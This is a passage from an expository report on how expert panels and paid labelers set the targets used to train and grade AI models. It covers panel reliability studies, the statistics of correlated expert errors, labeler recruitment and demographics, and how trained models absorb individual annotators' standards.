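The first row also shows high percent agreement with a modest kappa. The two figures imply that the coronary panels called only about 5 or 6 percent of scenarios inappropriate, and that when one panel did, a second agreed little more than half the time. When one panel called the procedure necessary, a second agreed about nine times in ten.

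Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to the same records of real patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of patients classed as inappropriately treated varied by 100 percent, so about twice as many fell into that category under the strictest panel's criteria as under the most lenient panel's. The share whose treatment was classed as necessary varied by 20 percent.

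These panels shared a list of nominees, a set of scenarios and a procedure. Panels recruited by different AI developers would have less in common, so they could well differ more. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of who happened to sit on each panel from the effect of how each discussion went.

Fitch and colleagues suggest that the method is most reliable where panels have solid evidence to extrapolate from and fairly objective outcomes. They call its reliability good for judging inappropriate coronary procedures and less than adequate for hysterectomy. The percent agreement fits that difference, but the two kappas, 0.52 and 0.51, are nearly identical. The kappa of 0.83 for necessary coronary procedures supports their suggestion better, if those cases have the strongest evidence.

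Later outcomes have given the method more support. In 1984, when only one randomized trial existed, a panel rated surgery to clear the carotid arteries in the neck. According to Fitch and colleagues, six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings of 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered about 30 percent of the operations surgeons were performing, so the trials didn't test the ratings that applied to most operations. In another study, patients who received a coronary procedure that a panel had called necessary were less likely to die than patients who met the same criteria but didn't receive it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, but they hadn't assigned the treatments at random.

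A panel's consistency with itself does not show that another panel would agree with it. Fitch and colleagues describe software that advised urologists on treating an enlarged prostate. For one type of patient, it gave a 96 percent probability that a panel would again find surgery appropriate if the rating process were repeated. The software calculated this from a single panel's ratings by looking for a consistent pattern across scenarios, but a new panel's ratings might follow a different pattern.

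### Who sits on the panel

Changing a panel's mix of specialties can change the standard more than choosing new members from the same specialties. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared an all-ophthalmologist panel with two multispecialty panels, one that met in person and one that worked by mail. All three rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers applied the ratings to the records of 1,020 operations.

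| Panel | Scenarios rated inappropriate | Actual operations rated appropriate | Actual operations rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists only | 0.4% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Several specialties, in person | 6.6% | 92% | 1.9% |
| Several specialties, by mail | 7.3% | 70% | 3.5% |

The ophthalmologists found cataract surgery inappropriate in about 12 scenarios, while each mixed panel found it inappropriate in about 200. Yet the ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person approved the same share of actual operations. Those operations matched only 259 of the scenarios, and surgeons had seldom operated in the circumstances the panels disagreed about. A developer who compares two panels on common questions could similarly find close agreement and miss large disagreements on rarer ones.

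The two mixed panels, in contrast, objected to nearly the same share of scenarios but differed by 22 points in the share of real operations they rated appropriate, mainly because the mail panel rated 26 percent of the operations uncertain. The other panel met in person, which may have resolved doubts that the mail panel kept. But there was only one panel of each kind, so the difference could also have come from the individual members.

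Studies of other procedures found a similar effect of specialty. Fitch and colleagues report that panels from a single discipline generally rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform a procedure give it the highest average ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes an example outside surgery. In a comparison of panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain, practitioners who used the treatment considered it appropriate for more conditions than those who didn't.

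People who perform a procedure may know its benefits better, or they may overrate what they do for a living. The ratings fit both explanations. Either way, the mix of specialties on a panel can decide the verdict. Suppose surgeons would rate a borderline operation 7 and family doctors would rate it 4. On a panel of nine with five surgeons, the median is 7 and the operation is rated appropriate. With four surgeons and five family doctors, the median is 4 and the operation is rated uncertain. Including several specialties, as Fitch and colleagues recommend, prevents any one from setting the standard alone, but someone must still choose how many seats each gets.

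### How procedure produces agreement

Recruitment often narrows the range of opinion before anyone rates anything. *When is referral from primary care to specialist services appropriate for survivors*, a British study of stroke care, used a RAND-style panel of ten people nominated by contacts. People who know each other professionally are more likely to have trained together, read the same journals and settled on the same habits. The panel included five professions, more than many panels do, but a clinical psychologist, a stroke physician and a representative of a patients' charity withdrew too late to be replaced, so the final standard contained nothing from the charity.

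Calibration sessions, in which labelers practice on sample items and compare scores, can remove simple misunderstandings, but they can also teach labelers a rule specific to one project. Suppose one project's trainer says that a reply without a crisis line number can never score above 2, and another's says that the number is unnecessary unless the user mentions a plan. Each panel could reach an internal kappa of 0.9 while the two panels gave opposite verdicts on most of the replies that the rules affect. Training doesn't guarantee agreement, since the psychiatrists still disagreed after 90 minutes of practice. When it does produce agreement, the scores may reflect the trainer's judgment rather than the labelers' own.

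Discussion has a similar double effect. The RAND method uses its second round to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misreading. It doesn't require members to agree, but their ratings still tend to converge. In *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) followed a Dutch panel of heart specialists through two rounds on 1,126 scenarios. Agreement rose. Most verdicts stayed the same, but a significant number moved from uncertain to definite. Members may have learned from one another, or the undecided may have followed the confident, and the second-round scores would look alike in either case.

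Who sits on a panel can matter most in borderline cases. After a Spanish panel had rated about 2,000 coronary scenarios, its organizers found 90 apparent contradictions, such as a procedure rated appropriate after a normal stress test but inappropriate after an abnormal one. Fitch and colleagues report that most of these verdicts would have been different if one or two members had changed their ratings slightly. The panel met again and unanimously changed some of them, almost always toward approving the procedure. The final list therefore contains unanimous decisions on some scenarios where the panel had originally been close to a different answer.

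Panels that must reach consensus put more pressure on their members. Coulter and colleagues describe the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, which kept members secluded until they agreed on a statement. They warn that dominant members can bias such panels, and that the result is often the "lowest common denominator". A developer who requires labelers to settle every disagreement before submitting a target puts them under the same pressure.

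Experts also agree more when they review someone else's answer than when they write their own. A randomized trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), measured this with 149 specialists who diagnose skin biopsies. Each read 18 slides, then reread them at least a year later. For some slides, the researchers included another specialist's real diagnosis at the second reading, chosen to be more or less serious than the participant's first. Compared with seeing no earlier diagnosis, seeing a more serious one made participants 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own, and a less serious one made them 1.38 times as likely to lower it. Trends were similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, and some participants changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

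Even a meaningless starting point can influence an expert's judgment. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, radiologists' first estimates of the chance of breast cancer closely followed random values. They then adjusted those estimates, but their final answers bore no relation to whether the mammogram showed cancer. The physicians who corrected rubrics for ClinAlign faced the same risk because each started from a complete draft by GPT-5.1.

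### Agreeing with a finished rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest agreement figures for expert rubrics. The test, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,100 legal and financial tasks and 19,356 scoring criteria written by 182 professionals. One expert wrote each task and its rubric, with weights from −10 to 10, and a second expert reviewed and edited it. Finally, an expert who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. These experts agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria and rejected about one per rubric on average.

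The 93.9 percent agreement is useful evidence that the criteria are seldom wrong or irrelevant. But correcting it for chance isn't meaningful, because the author of a rubric implicitly agrees with all of it. If one rater always agrees and the other agrees 93.9 percent of the time, chance agreement is also 93.9 percent, so kappa, the chance-corrected score, is zero however carefully the second rater reads. The written reasons are a better safeguard against careless approval than the percentage.

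The 93.9 percent figure also doesn't measure what a second expert would have written from scratch. One PRBench task asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without a forced sale. The rubric gives 10 points for at least three numerical early warning triggers and another 10 for naming all four of a set of follow-up steps. A second banker could accept both criteria as accurate and relevant, yet might never have thought to require three triggers or might have given them 2 points. The reviewers judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, so we can't tell from their approval whether they would have chosen the same weights or which criteria they would have added.

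Agreement was lower when experts used the rubrics to grade answers, as it was with HealthBench's consensus criteria. Two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, and their kappa for whether an answer met each criterion was 0.589. They would have had more to disagree about if each had written their own rubric.

### How much nine experts know together

If experts share influences, adding more of them brings less new information than their number suggests. Suppose each expert's score has the same error variance s², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of the average of n scores is

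s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent experts it would be s² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more experts brings this effective number closer to 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so here it can never exceed two.

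| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 9 experts | Unlimited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies such limits in general and describes them as "remarkably low". The correlation in the formula is between errors, so a developer can't get it from a kappa or an intraclass correlation. Measuring it requires answers from outside the panel, which are scarcest in the fields that depend most on expert panels. The value of 0.5 is therefore only illustrative for human experts.

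Researchers have measured how correlated errors are in panels of AI models that grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same ability. Picking models from different companies didn't help much, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Experts from different hospitals may likewise have learned from the same textbook. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 AI judges on two collections of human-rated answers, which limits such a panel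 to the equivalent of about two independent judges.

People did better on Kohli's task, where ten of them were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the pooled answers, so the figure leaves out the effect of anything that particular people shared, such as a trainer or a meeting. A panel of specialists who trained and conferred together could have a much higher correlation.

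The source of the correlation between experts' errors matters. Suppose 20 percent of the error variance is common to the whole profession, 30 percent is common to one panel, and the rest is individual. The correlation within the panel is then 0.5, so nine members are equivalent to 1.8 independent experts. Doubling the panel to 18 raises that only to 1.9. Splitting the same 18 people into two separate panels raises it to 2.6, because the errors specific to each panel partly cancel out. The profession's shared errors would remain however many panels a developer convened.

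### Condorcet's jury theorem

Much of people's confidence in panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it for a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and they are right or wrong independently of each other, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, if each expert is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time on a panel of three and 90 percent of the time on a panel of nine.

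Suppose that on half of all questions, the experts follow a shared guideline that is right 70 percent of the time. On the other half they judge independently, and each is right 70 percent of the time. Any two experts' errors then have a correlation of 0.5. A majority of nine is right 80 percent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 85 percent.

In this example, when the nine experts who share a guideline all agree, they are wrong 29 percent of the time, hardly less often than one expert alone. Nine independent experts who all agreed would be wrong about once in 2,000 times.

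Experts can make the same errors without talking to each other. *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent because no voter influenced another. Shared evidence, concepts and methods make voters right or wrong together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in court, and many expert panels, respond to a common body of evidence, so adding members can't make up for misleading evidence. Secret ballots and separate rooms keep members from influencing each other, but they don't remove errors that come from what the members share.

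Mathematicians can restore independence by considering only cases in which the shared influences are the same, but in some of those cases the guideline will be misleading. If each expert has a 40 percent chance of being right on such questions, a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. Where psychiatrists disagree about how warm a reply should be, there may be no correct answer for a larger panel to approach, and a second panel can show only whether the first one's preference is common.

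### The case for a well-run panel

Developers can reasonably reply that they need a standard from somewhere, and that a well-run panel is better than one expert or none. The evidence mostly supports them. In the example with the shared guideline, a panel of nine experts is right 80 percent of the time and a single expert 70 percent. Coulter and colleagues say the three-way replication found RAND panels much less variable than physicians who decide alone. A 2012 review by Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, reaches the conclusion in its title, although Shekelle co-wrote it. The best single expert might do as well as the panel, as the best single model did in Kohli's main test, but a developer would need cases with known answers to identify that expert.

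A panel can be better than one expert and still have its own standard, and how much that matters depends on how people use the standard. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that a panel's criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual's care. If a strict panel judges twice as many operations unnecessary at every hospital, a ranking of the hospitals may still be right. But when a patient asks a chatbot whether to have the operation, the answer may depend on which panel set the target. A patient who doubts that answer will meet the same panel's standard by asking the same model again, whereas someone who doubts a surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon with different habits.

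## Who the labelers are and whether their background predicts their judgments

The choice of experts can change a panel's verdict, so it matters how developers find their labelers and whom they hire. One of the most detailed accounts is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the labelers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came just before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were generalists who wrote example answers to many kinds of requests and ranked the model's answers.

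### Forty contractors and 19 survey answers

OpenAI's researchers chose contractors partly by how often their judgments matched the researchers' own. The researchers marked a set of texts as sensitive or not, ranked several answers to the same requests, and measured how often each applicant made the same choices. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers asked about topics and groups because the company couldn't legally select contractors by demographics. The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a score of 6, but the final choice was subjective.

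Screening like this removes careless applicants, but also careful ones whose judgments differ from the researchers'. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the model follows the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Yet the screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, less than the 77.3 percent for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without screening.

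Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as white, about three quarters were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, with four people each. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. More than half the team didn't reply, so the share of Southeast Asian contractors could have been anywhere from 25 to 78 percent. The ethnic categories are also doubtful, because the published list has no South Asian option and the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian" instead.

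*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports a similar survey of 21 labelers, who were more likely to be white and American than those surveyed two years later. Neither group resembles a panel of specialists.

OpenAI later disclosed less about the people who train its general models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose values this kind of training passes on, notes the lack of detail and relies on information about the InstructGPT contractors instead. Accounts of specialist panels from 2025 and 2026 tend to give the number of labelers and their credentials. OpenAI says that the roughly 170 clinicians who worked on ChatGPT's mental health replies came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. PRBench's panel had 182 legal and financial professionals, and LEXRUBRIC's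 lawyers had all passed the national qualifying examination. Credentials show that labelers were competent to judge, but not which tradition they trained in or why they took the job.

### The market for expert labelers

Many developers now buy professional judgment from intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of their workers for an investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quoted it in March. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), opens with a former journalist, whom Dzieza calls Katya. She had moved into content marketing and lost that work to ChatGPT. A job advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked about her résumé. A few weeks later, the company offered her work if she signed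 a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software.

Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and referred to the developer only as "the client". Some workers find out, but their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues.

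Keeping a model's purpose secret from labelers could affect the targets they write. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context, and a labeler who doesn't know the model's purpose lacks context for every question. A lawyer might want a long list of exceptions in an answer for other lawyers and a short warning in an answer for tenants facing eviction. If the project doesn't name the audience, each lawyer has to guess who it is.

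The intermediaries advertise their most impressive recruits. Surge AI mentions lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court, Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Reporters describe a more mixed workforce. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, full-time employees working extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Both descriptions can be true, since a firm can employ a few eminent lawyers and thousands of people between jobs, but neither shows what a typical labeler is like. Companies choose whom to advertise, unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to journalists, and many of the people Dzieza quotes came from writing and television, where conditions may differ from those in medicine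 or law.

Supervision also affects who remains on a project. The monitoring software, Insightful, records working time to the second, and the firms say they need it to count hours accurately and catch cheating. Almost all the workers told Dzieza that projects became more demanding over time while deadlines shortened and pay fell. Managers replaced people who couldn't keep up. One television writer switched the timer off while reading instructions to look faster. By the end of such a project, the panel will contain more people who work quickly, or who can afford to work unpaid, than it did at the start.

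Time pressure can also change whose judgment a training target reflects. One retail specialist had to invent requests that an AI model would fail at. As her time limit dropped from eight hours to three and a half, she began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to do it, then asked another chatbot to make the result sound human. The firms strictly forbid this because they are selling human expertise. A developer who received her work would have credited her with ideas that came partly from a chatbot.

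### Where groups of labelers differ

In most large studies of labelers' backgrounds, members of the public rate offensive or unsafe text. These studies therefore offer only indirect evidence about specialists, but some have far more raters per item than any expert panel.

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans from several age and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the team removed 19 unreliable raters, each conversation still had 104 ratings, while most projects collect three to five.

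*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Seventy percent of Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of white raters. The researchers chose it as an illustration, and a racial difference is easy to understand when the subject is lynching, so the gap in a typical conversation is probably smaller.

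The same team also analyzed about 101,000 ratings by 252 people in the United States and India. Race alone made no clear difference after adjusting for gender, age and education, but some combinations of traits did. The odds that an East Asian woman would rate a conversation unsafe were 53.5 percent lower than the odds for a white man, while South Asian women were less likely than white raters to rate a conversation "safe." Age had a strong effect, but its direction is unclear because older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the paper's text and fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a caption.

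It is hard to tell from this analysis how much background matters overall. The traits and other general factors in the main model, including combinations of traits, accounted for about 30 percent of the variation. However, one of those factors was the phase in which the team collected the ratings, which had the largest effect, partly because the last phase used different conversations. Background alone must therefore account for less than that 30 percent, but the published figures don't show how much less.

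Other datasets show different patterns. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined tweets that people had labeled as sexist or not, and found no significant effect of gender or age but a very large effect of region. The odds that a rater from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If a rater in the comparison group had a 50 percent chance of calling a tweet sexist, a rater from Africa would have about a 6 percent chance. Yet 92 percent of the variation in labels came from differences between tweets.

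Some apparent effects of background may come from how researchers analyze the ratings. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed one collection in which 262 people had rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and another in which 1,385 people had rated posts for hate speech. When the analysis gave each rater a personal baseline, no trait had a reliable effect by itself in either collection, although an earlier analysis of the Reddit ratings had found such effects.

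The Reddit raters each supplied about 50 ratings. Suppose one group contains ten people, two of whom are extremely harsh. An analysis that treats the group's 500 ratings as independent will find strong evidence that its members are harsh, but one that accounts for there being only ten raters will not.

Maurer and colleagues found that some traits mattered for certain texts. Hateful words had little effect on how younger raters scored a comment, but the effect was larger among older raters. Averaging over all the comments would hide an effect like this, much as two psychiatrists can have similar average scores and still disagree about disclaimers.

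### Why a group predicts little about one person

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether background helps predict an individual labeler's judgments, using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether comments were toxic. The basic model had a separate component for each labeler, trained on that labeler's own judgments. The researchers then added components shared by all labelers of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned labelers at random to groups of the same sizes.

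The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, predictions for men scored 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the basic model already had around 20 judgments from each person, which could have given it the same information as the person's group.

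In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 Americans. Some models received only the text, some also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received the text and an identification number for the rater. When the models predicted how raters in the training data would judge new texts, the four traits improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

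The team then found that the traits had helped with familiar raters almost entirely when a rater's combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The benefit disappeared for common combinations, so the models had learned the habits of particular people and almost nothing about the groups they belonged to.

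These experiments covered a few traits, American raters and fairly small models, so they don't rule out better demographic predictions elsewhere. Politics is one likely exception. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a rater to a model. Demographic details helped a great deal in a survey of American political opinions, mainly because they included political affiliation, but added little in the other datasets. A sample of the person's past ratings was generally the best guide, and a short written summary of the values behind those ratings kept more than 70 percent of their benefit in the four largest datasets.

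Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups according to these summaries. For DICES, two groups captured 60 percent of the useful information about individual raters, and eight did about as well as giving each rater a personal summary. So the raters did form groups, but not by the usual demographic categories.

Groups can have clearly different averages even when most of the variation lies within them. Take two equally large groups whose members vary in strictness by the same amount, with averages d standard deviations apart. The share of all the variation that comes from the difference between the groups is

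share = d² / (d² + 4).

The last column of the table assumes that strictness follows a bell curve in each group.

| Gap between averages (standard deviations) | Share of variation between groups | Chance that a random member of the stricter group is the stricter of two people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 76% |

A study with thousands of raters would easily detect a gap of half a standard deviation between two groups' average strictness. But someone who used that gap to guess whether a person from one group was stricter than a person from the other would be wrong more than a third of the time. Treating a group's average as a description of each member is called the ecological fallacy.

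Even the lynching conversation follows this pattern. Of the raters, 16 of 23 Black raters and 9 of 25 white raters called it unsafe, and race accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in those 48 verdicts. Guessing "unsafe" for every rater would be right 52 percent of the time, while guessing according to race would be right 67 percent of the time.

A majority vote widens the gap. Five white raters picked at random would vote the conversation unsafe about 25 percent of the time, while five Black raters picked the same way would do so about 84 percent of the time. A developer can therefore learn little about one labeler's judgment from that person's group, but can still change a target by drawing the whole panel from one group. This happens only on questions where the groups differ, and those are hard to identify in advance.

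### Traits that matter among experts

Specialists differ in ways that age, gender and ethnicity don't capture. The ophthalmologists who approved nearly every scenario for cataract surgery were judging a procedure in their own specialty, unlike the mixed panels. This is better evidence about expert panels than ratings of social media posts, although it comes from only a few panels.

A labeler's job can also matter. Safety specialists labeled the same 350 DICES conversations, with one giving a verdict and a pool of five checking it. Aroyo and colleagues found that these labels differed from the public raters' majority on 34 percent of the conversations. The specialists called 30 percent unsafe that the public considered safe, and 4 percent safe that the public considered unsafe. They may have noticed dangers that the public missed, but they also write the guidelines for raters, so they may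 instead have been applying a stricter company policy.

The effect of experience is harder to interpret. In the American study of breast biopsies, pathologists who read fewer breast cases each week, or who worked outside academic centers, matched the reference diagnoses less often. Frequent practice probably makes pathologists better at reading biopsies. But prominent specialists set the reference diagnoses, so academic pathologists may have matched them more often partly because they had learned the same conventions.

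A patient's country affects both the right medical answer and whether they can act on it. Advice to get a scan tomorrow is useless to someone who lives a day's journey from a hospital. OpenAI tried to cover such differences in HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, spoke 49 languages and came from 26 specialties, a much broader panel than most.

Despite that breadth, the panel has few doctors of any particular kind. An even spread would give about four physicians per country and ten per specialty. There are 1,560 possible pairings of country and specialty, so most would have no physician. Most replies had only two physician judges, who can't reflect 60 countries. Borgohain and Mariathas could only guess each physician's specialty, so their analysis doesn't show whether cardiologists and family doctors favored different replies.

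Developers could learn more about how their experts differ by asking for their opinions than by surveying their demographics. Among public raters, past judgments and stated values predicted new judgments better than demographics did. Before a project begins, a panel of therapists could all score the same sample cases and answer questions about their training and about when a chatbot should refer a user to a person. No large study has yet shown that this works as well for specialists, but it would at least record the differences that clinicians consider important.

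### Who agrees to do the work

Every labeler has also agreed to train an AI model, and people who refuse may hold different views about what the model should do. If 30 percent of therapists think a chatbot should never counsel a suicidal user, and they are a quarter as likely as their colleagues to accept this work, they will make up only about 10 percent of the therapists who accept. A panel of nine drawn at random from those who accept would have a 40 percent chance of including none of them, compared with 4 percent for a panel drawn from the whole profession.

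The numbers are invented, and real refusals may depend more on money and time than on principle. Mimi, a television writer who had worked for Mercor for months, told Dzieza that she had strong misgivings, but she was a single mother and needed the income. A clinician with a full practice might approve of the project but have no time for it. The panel would then lack busy clinicians, whose habits may differ from those of colleagues with more time.

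A second panel from the same platform would probably have the same gaps, because the same people would have turned down the work. The two panels could agree closely and still differ from the profession. To check for that difference, a developer would need judgments from specialists who don't normally do this work, and might have to pay them considerably more.

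## How much of its labelers a trained model takes in

A panel's peculiar standard affects users only if the model learns it. Suppose one panel wants a crisis line in 60 percent of a chatbot's replies to distressed users, and an equally qualified panel wants it in 40 percent. A model trained on the first panel's targets might include the line in about 60 percent of replies, matching its labelers. Or it might include the line in 95 percent, exaggerating a preference that its labelers held only mildly. A separate possibility is that the model does worse by the second panel's standard than by the first's. Low scores from the second panel alone wouldn't establish this, because a badly trained model could score poorly with both panels.

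### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on each of eleven doctors' judgments. The doctors, all intensive care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow, rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable with little support) to E (severely unstable). Each record listed the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, oxygen supply, and doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline at one moment.

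The team trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on each consultant's 60 ratings. They then ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

| What the kappa compares | Fleiss' kappa |
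|---|---|
| The group on the Glasgow records | 0.383 |
| The eleven models on all the Bern records | 0.236 |
| The models on patients about to leave alive | 0.174 |
| The models on patients about to die | 0.267 |

Between pairs of models, kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. The first figure in the table could compare either the consultants' ratings or their models' outputs. The paper gives it only in the abstract, as "internal validation", and doesn't specify which. Even if it compares the ratings, the drop from 0.383 to 0.236 wouldn't show that training exaggerated the consultants' differences, because kappa depends on the mix of cases and the Bern patients were a different mix.

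Models trained on different consultants' ratings could class the same records very differently. Of the 1,300 records from patients about to be discharged alive, one consultant's model classed 1,070 as A and another's classed 156 as A. The models also relied on different measurements to decide that a patient was stable: the dose of noradrenaline mattered most in one consultant's model, and the oxygen supply in another's.

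It is harder to say how much of this came from the consultants. On Glasgow records held back from training, each model matched its own consultant's rating between 50 and 77 percent of the time, so some models had learned their consultant's standard only roughly. Sixty records are very few for five categories, and one consultant had rated only one patient E, the most severe category, so that model had a single example of it. Two models trained on fresh ratings from the same consultant might also have disagreed a good deal, but the team did not train such a pair. They also did not score each model against the other ten consultants' ratings, which would have shown whether a model fits its own labeler better than it fits that labeler's colleagues. There is still some evidence of a real difference. Of the two consultants whose models reproduced their ratings best after training, one had put 3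 percent of patients in category C and the other 37 percent, and their models agreed with a kappa of only 0.27 in Bern.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested whether combining the consultants' ratings would help. They trained one model on the majority rating of all eleven consultants and another on the majority rating of the most "learnable" ones, apparently the three whose own models had reproduced at least 70 percent of their ratings. They counted a model's output as correct if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died.

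| Model trained on | Share correct in Bern |
|---|---|
| Majority of all eleven consultants | 25.4% |
| Average of the eleven separate models | 30.3% |
| Majority of the most learnable consultants | 43.8% |
| Best single consultant | 50.1% |

The team concluded that developers should check how learnable each expert's ratings are before seeking a consensus. But this scoring counts B, C and D as wrong for every patient, so a model that rated everyone A would have scored 50 percent, as good as the best of the eleven. The three learnable consultants' models also gave A correctly most often to patients about to leave, so their advantage may have come mainly from giving A more often.

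A second test supports this suspicion. The team gave simpler decision-tree models five hourly readings for each of 1,064 Bern patients and averaged the ratings, with A counting as 1 and E as 5. In the more lenient version, an average of 3 or below counted as a prediction that the patient would leave alive, and 4 or above as a prediction of death. Sylolypavan and colleagues report that the selective majority correctly predicted the outcome for 480 patients and the full majority for 473. Eight of the eleven individual models beat both. The best, with 551, was trained on the ratings of the consultant whose ratings had been the least learnable. Choosing consultants for their consistency therefore helped under one scoring rule and made almost no difference under another. The full majority did worse than the typical individual model in both tests, so it isn't safe to assume that a vote among experts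 always improves a target.

### Learning the habits of whoever wrote the example

Geva, Goldberg and Berant found traces of individual labelers in language models in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). They examined three collections of test questions written by paid members of the public. A few people had written most of the questions in two of the collections. One person had written 24 percent of the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

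The team trained BERT, an early language model from Google, with and without a code identifying each question's writer. The code raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the rise from 53.6 to 55.3 percent could have been due to chance. A writer's identity should be irrelevant to the right answer, but a model can use a writer's habits to guess it. If one writer tends to make the correct option the longest, a model that recognizes the writer can pick the longest option without understanding the question.

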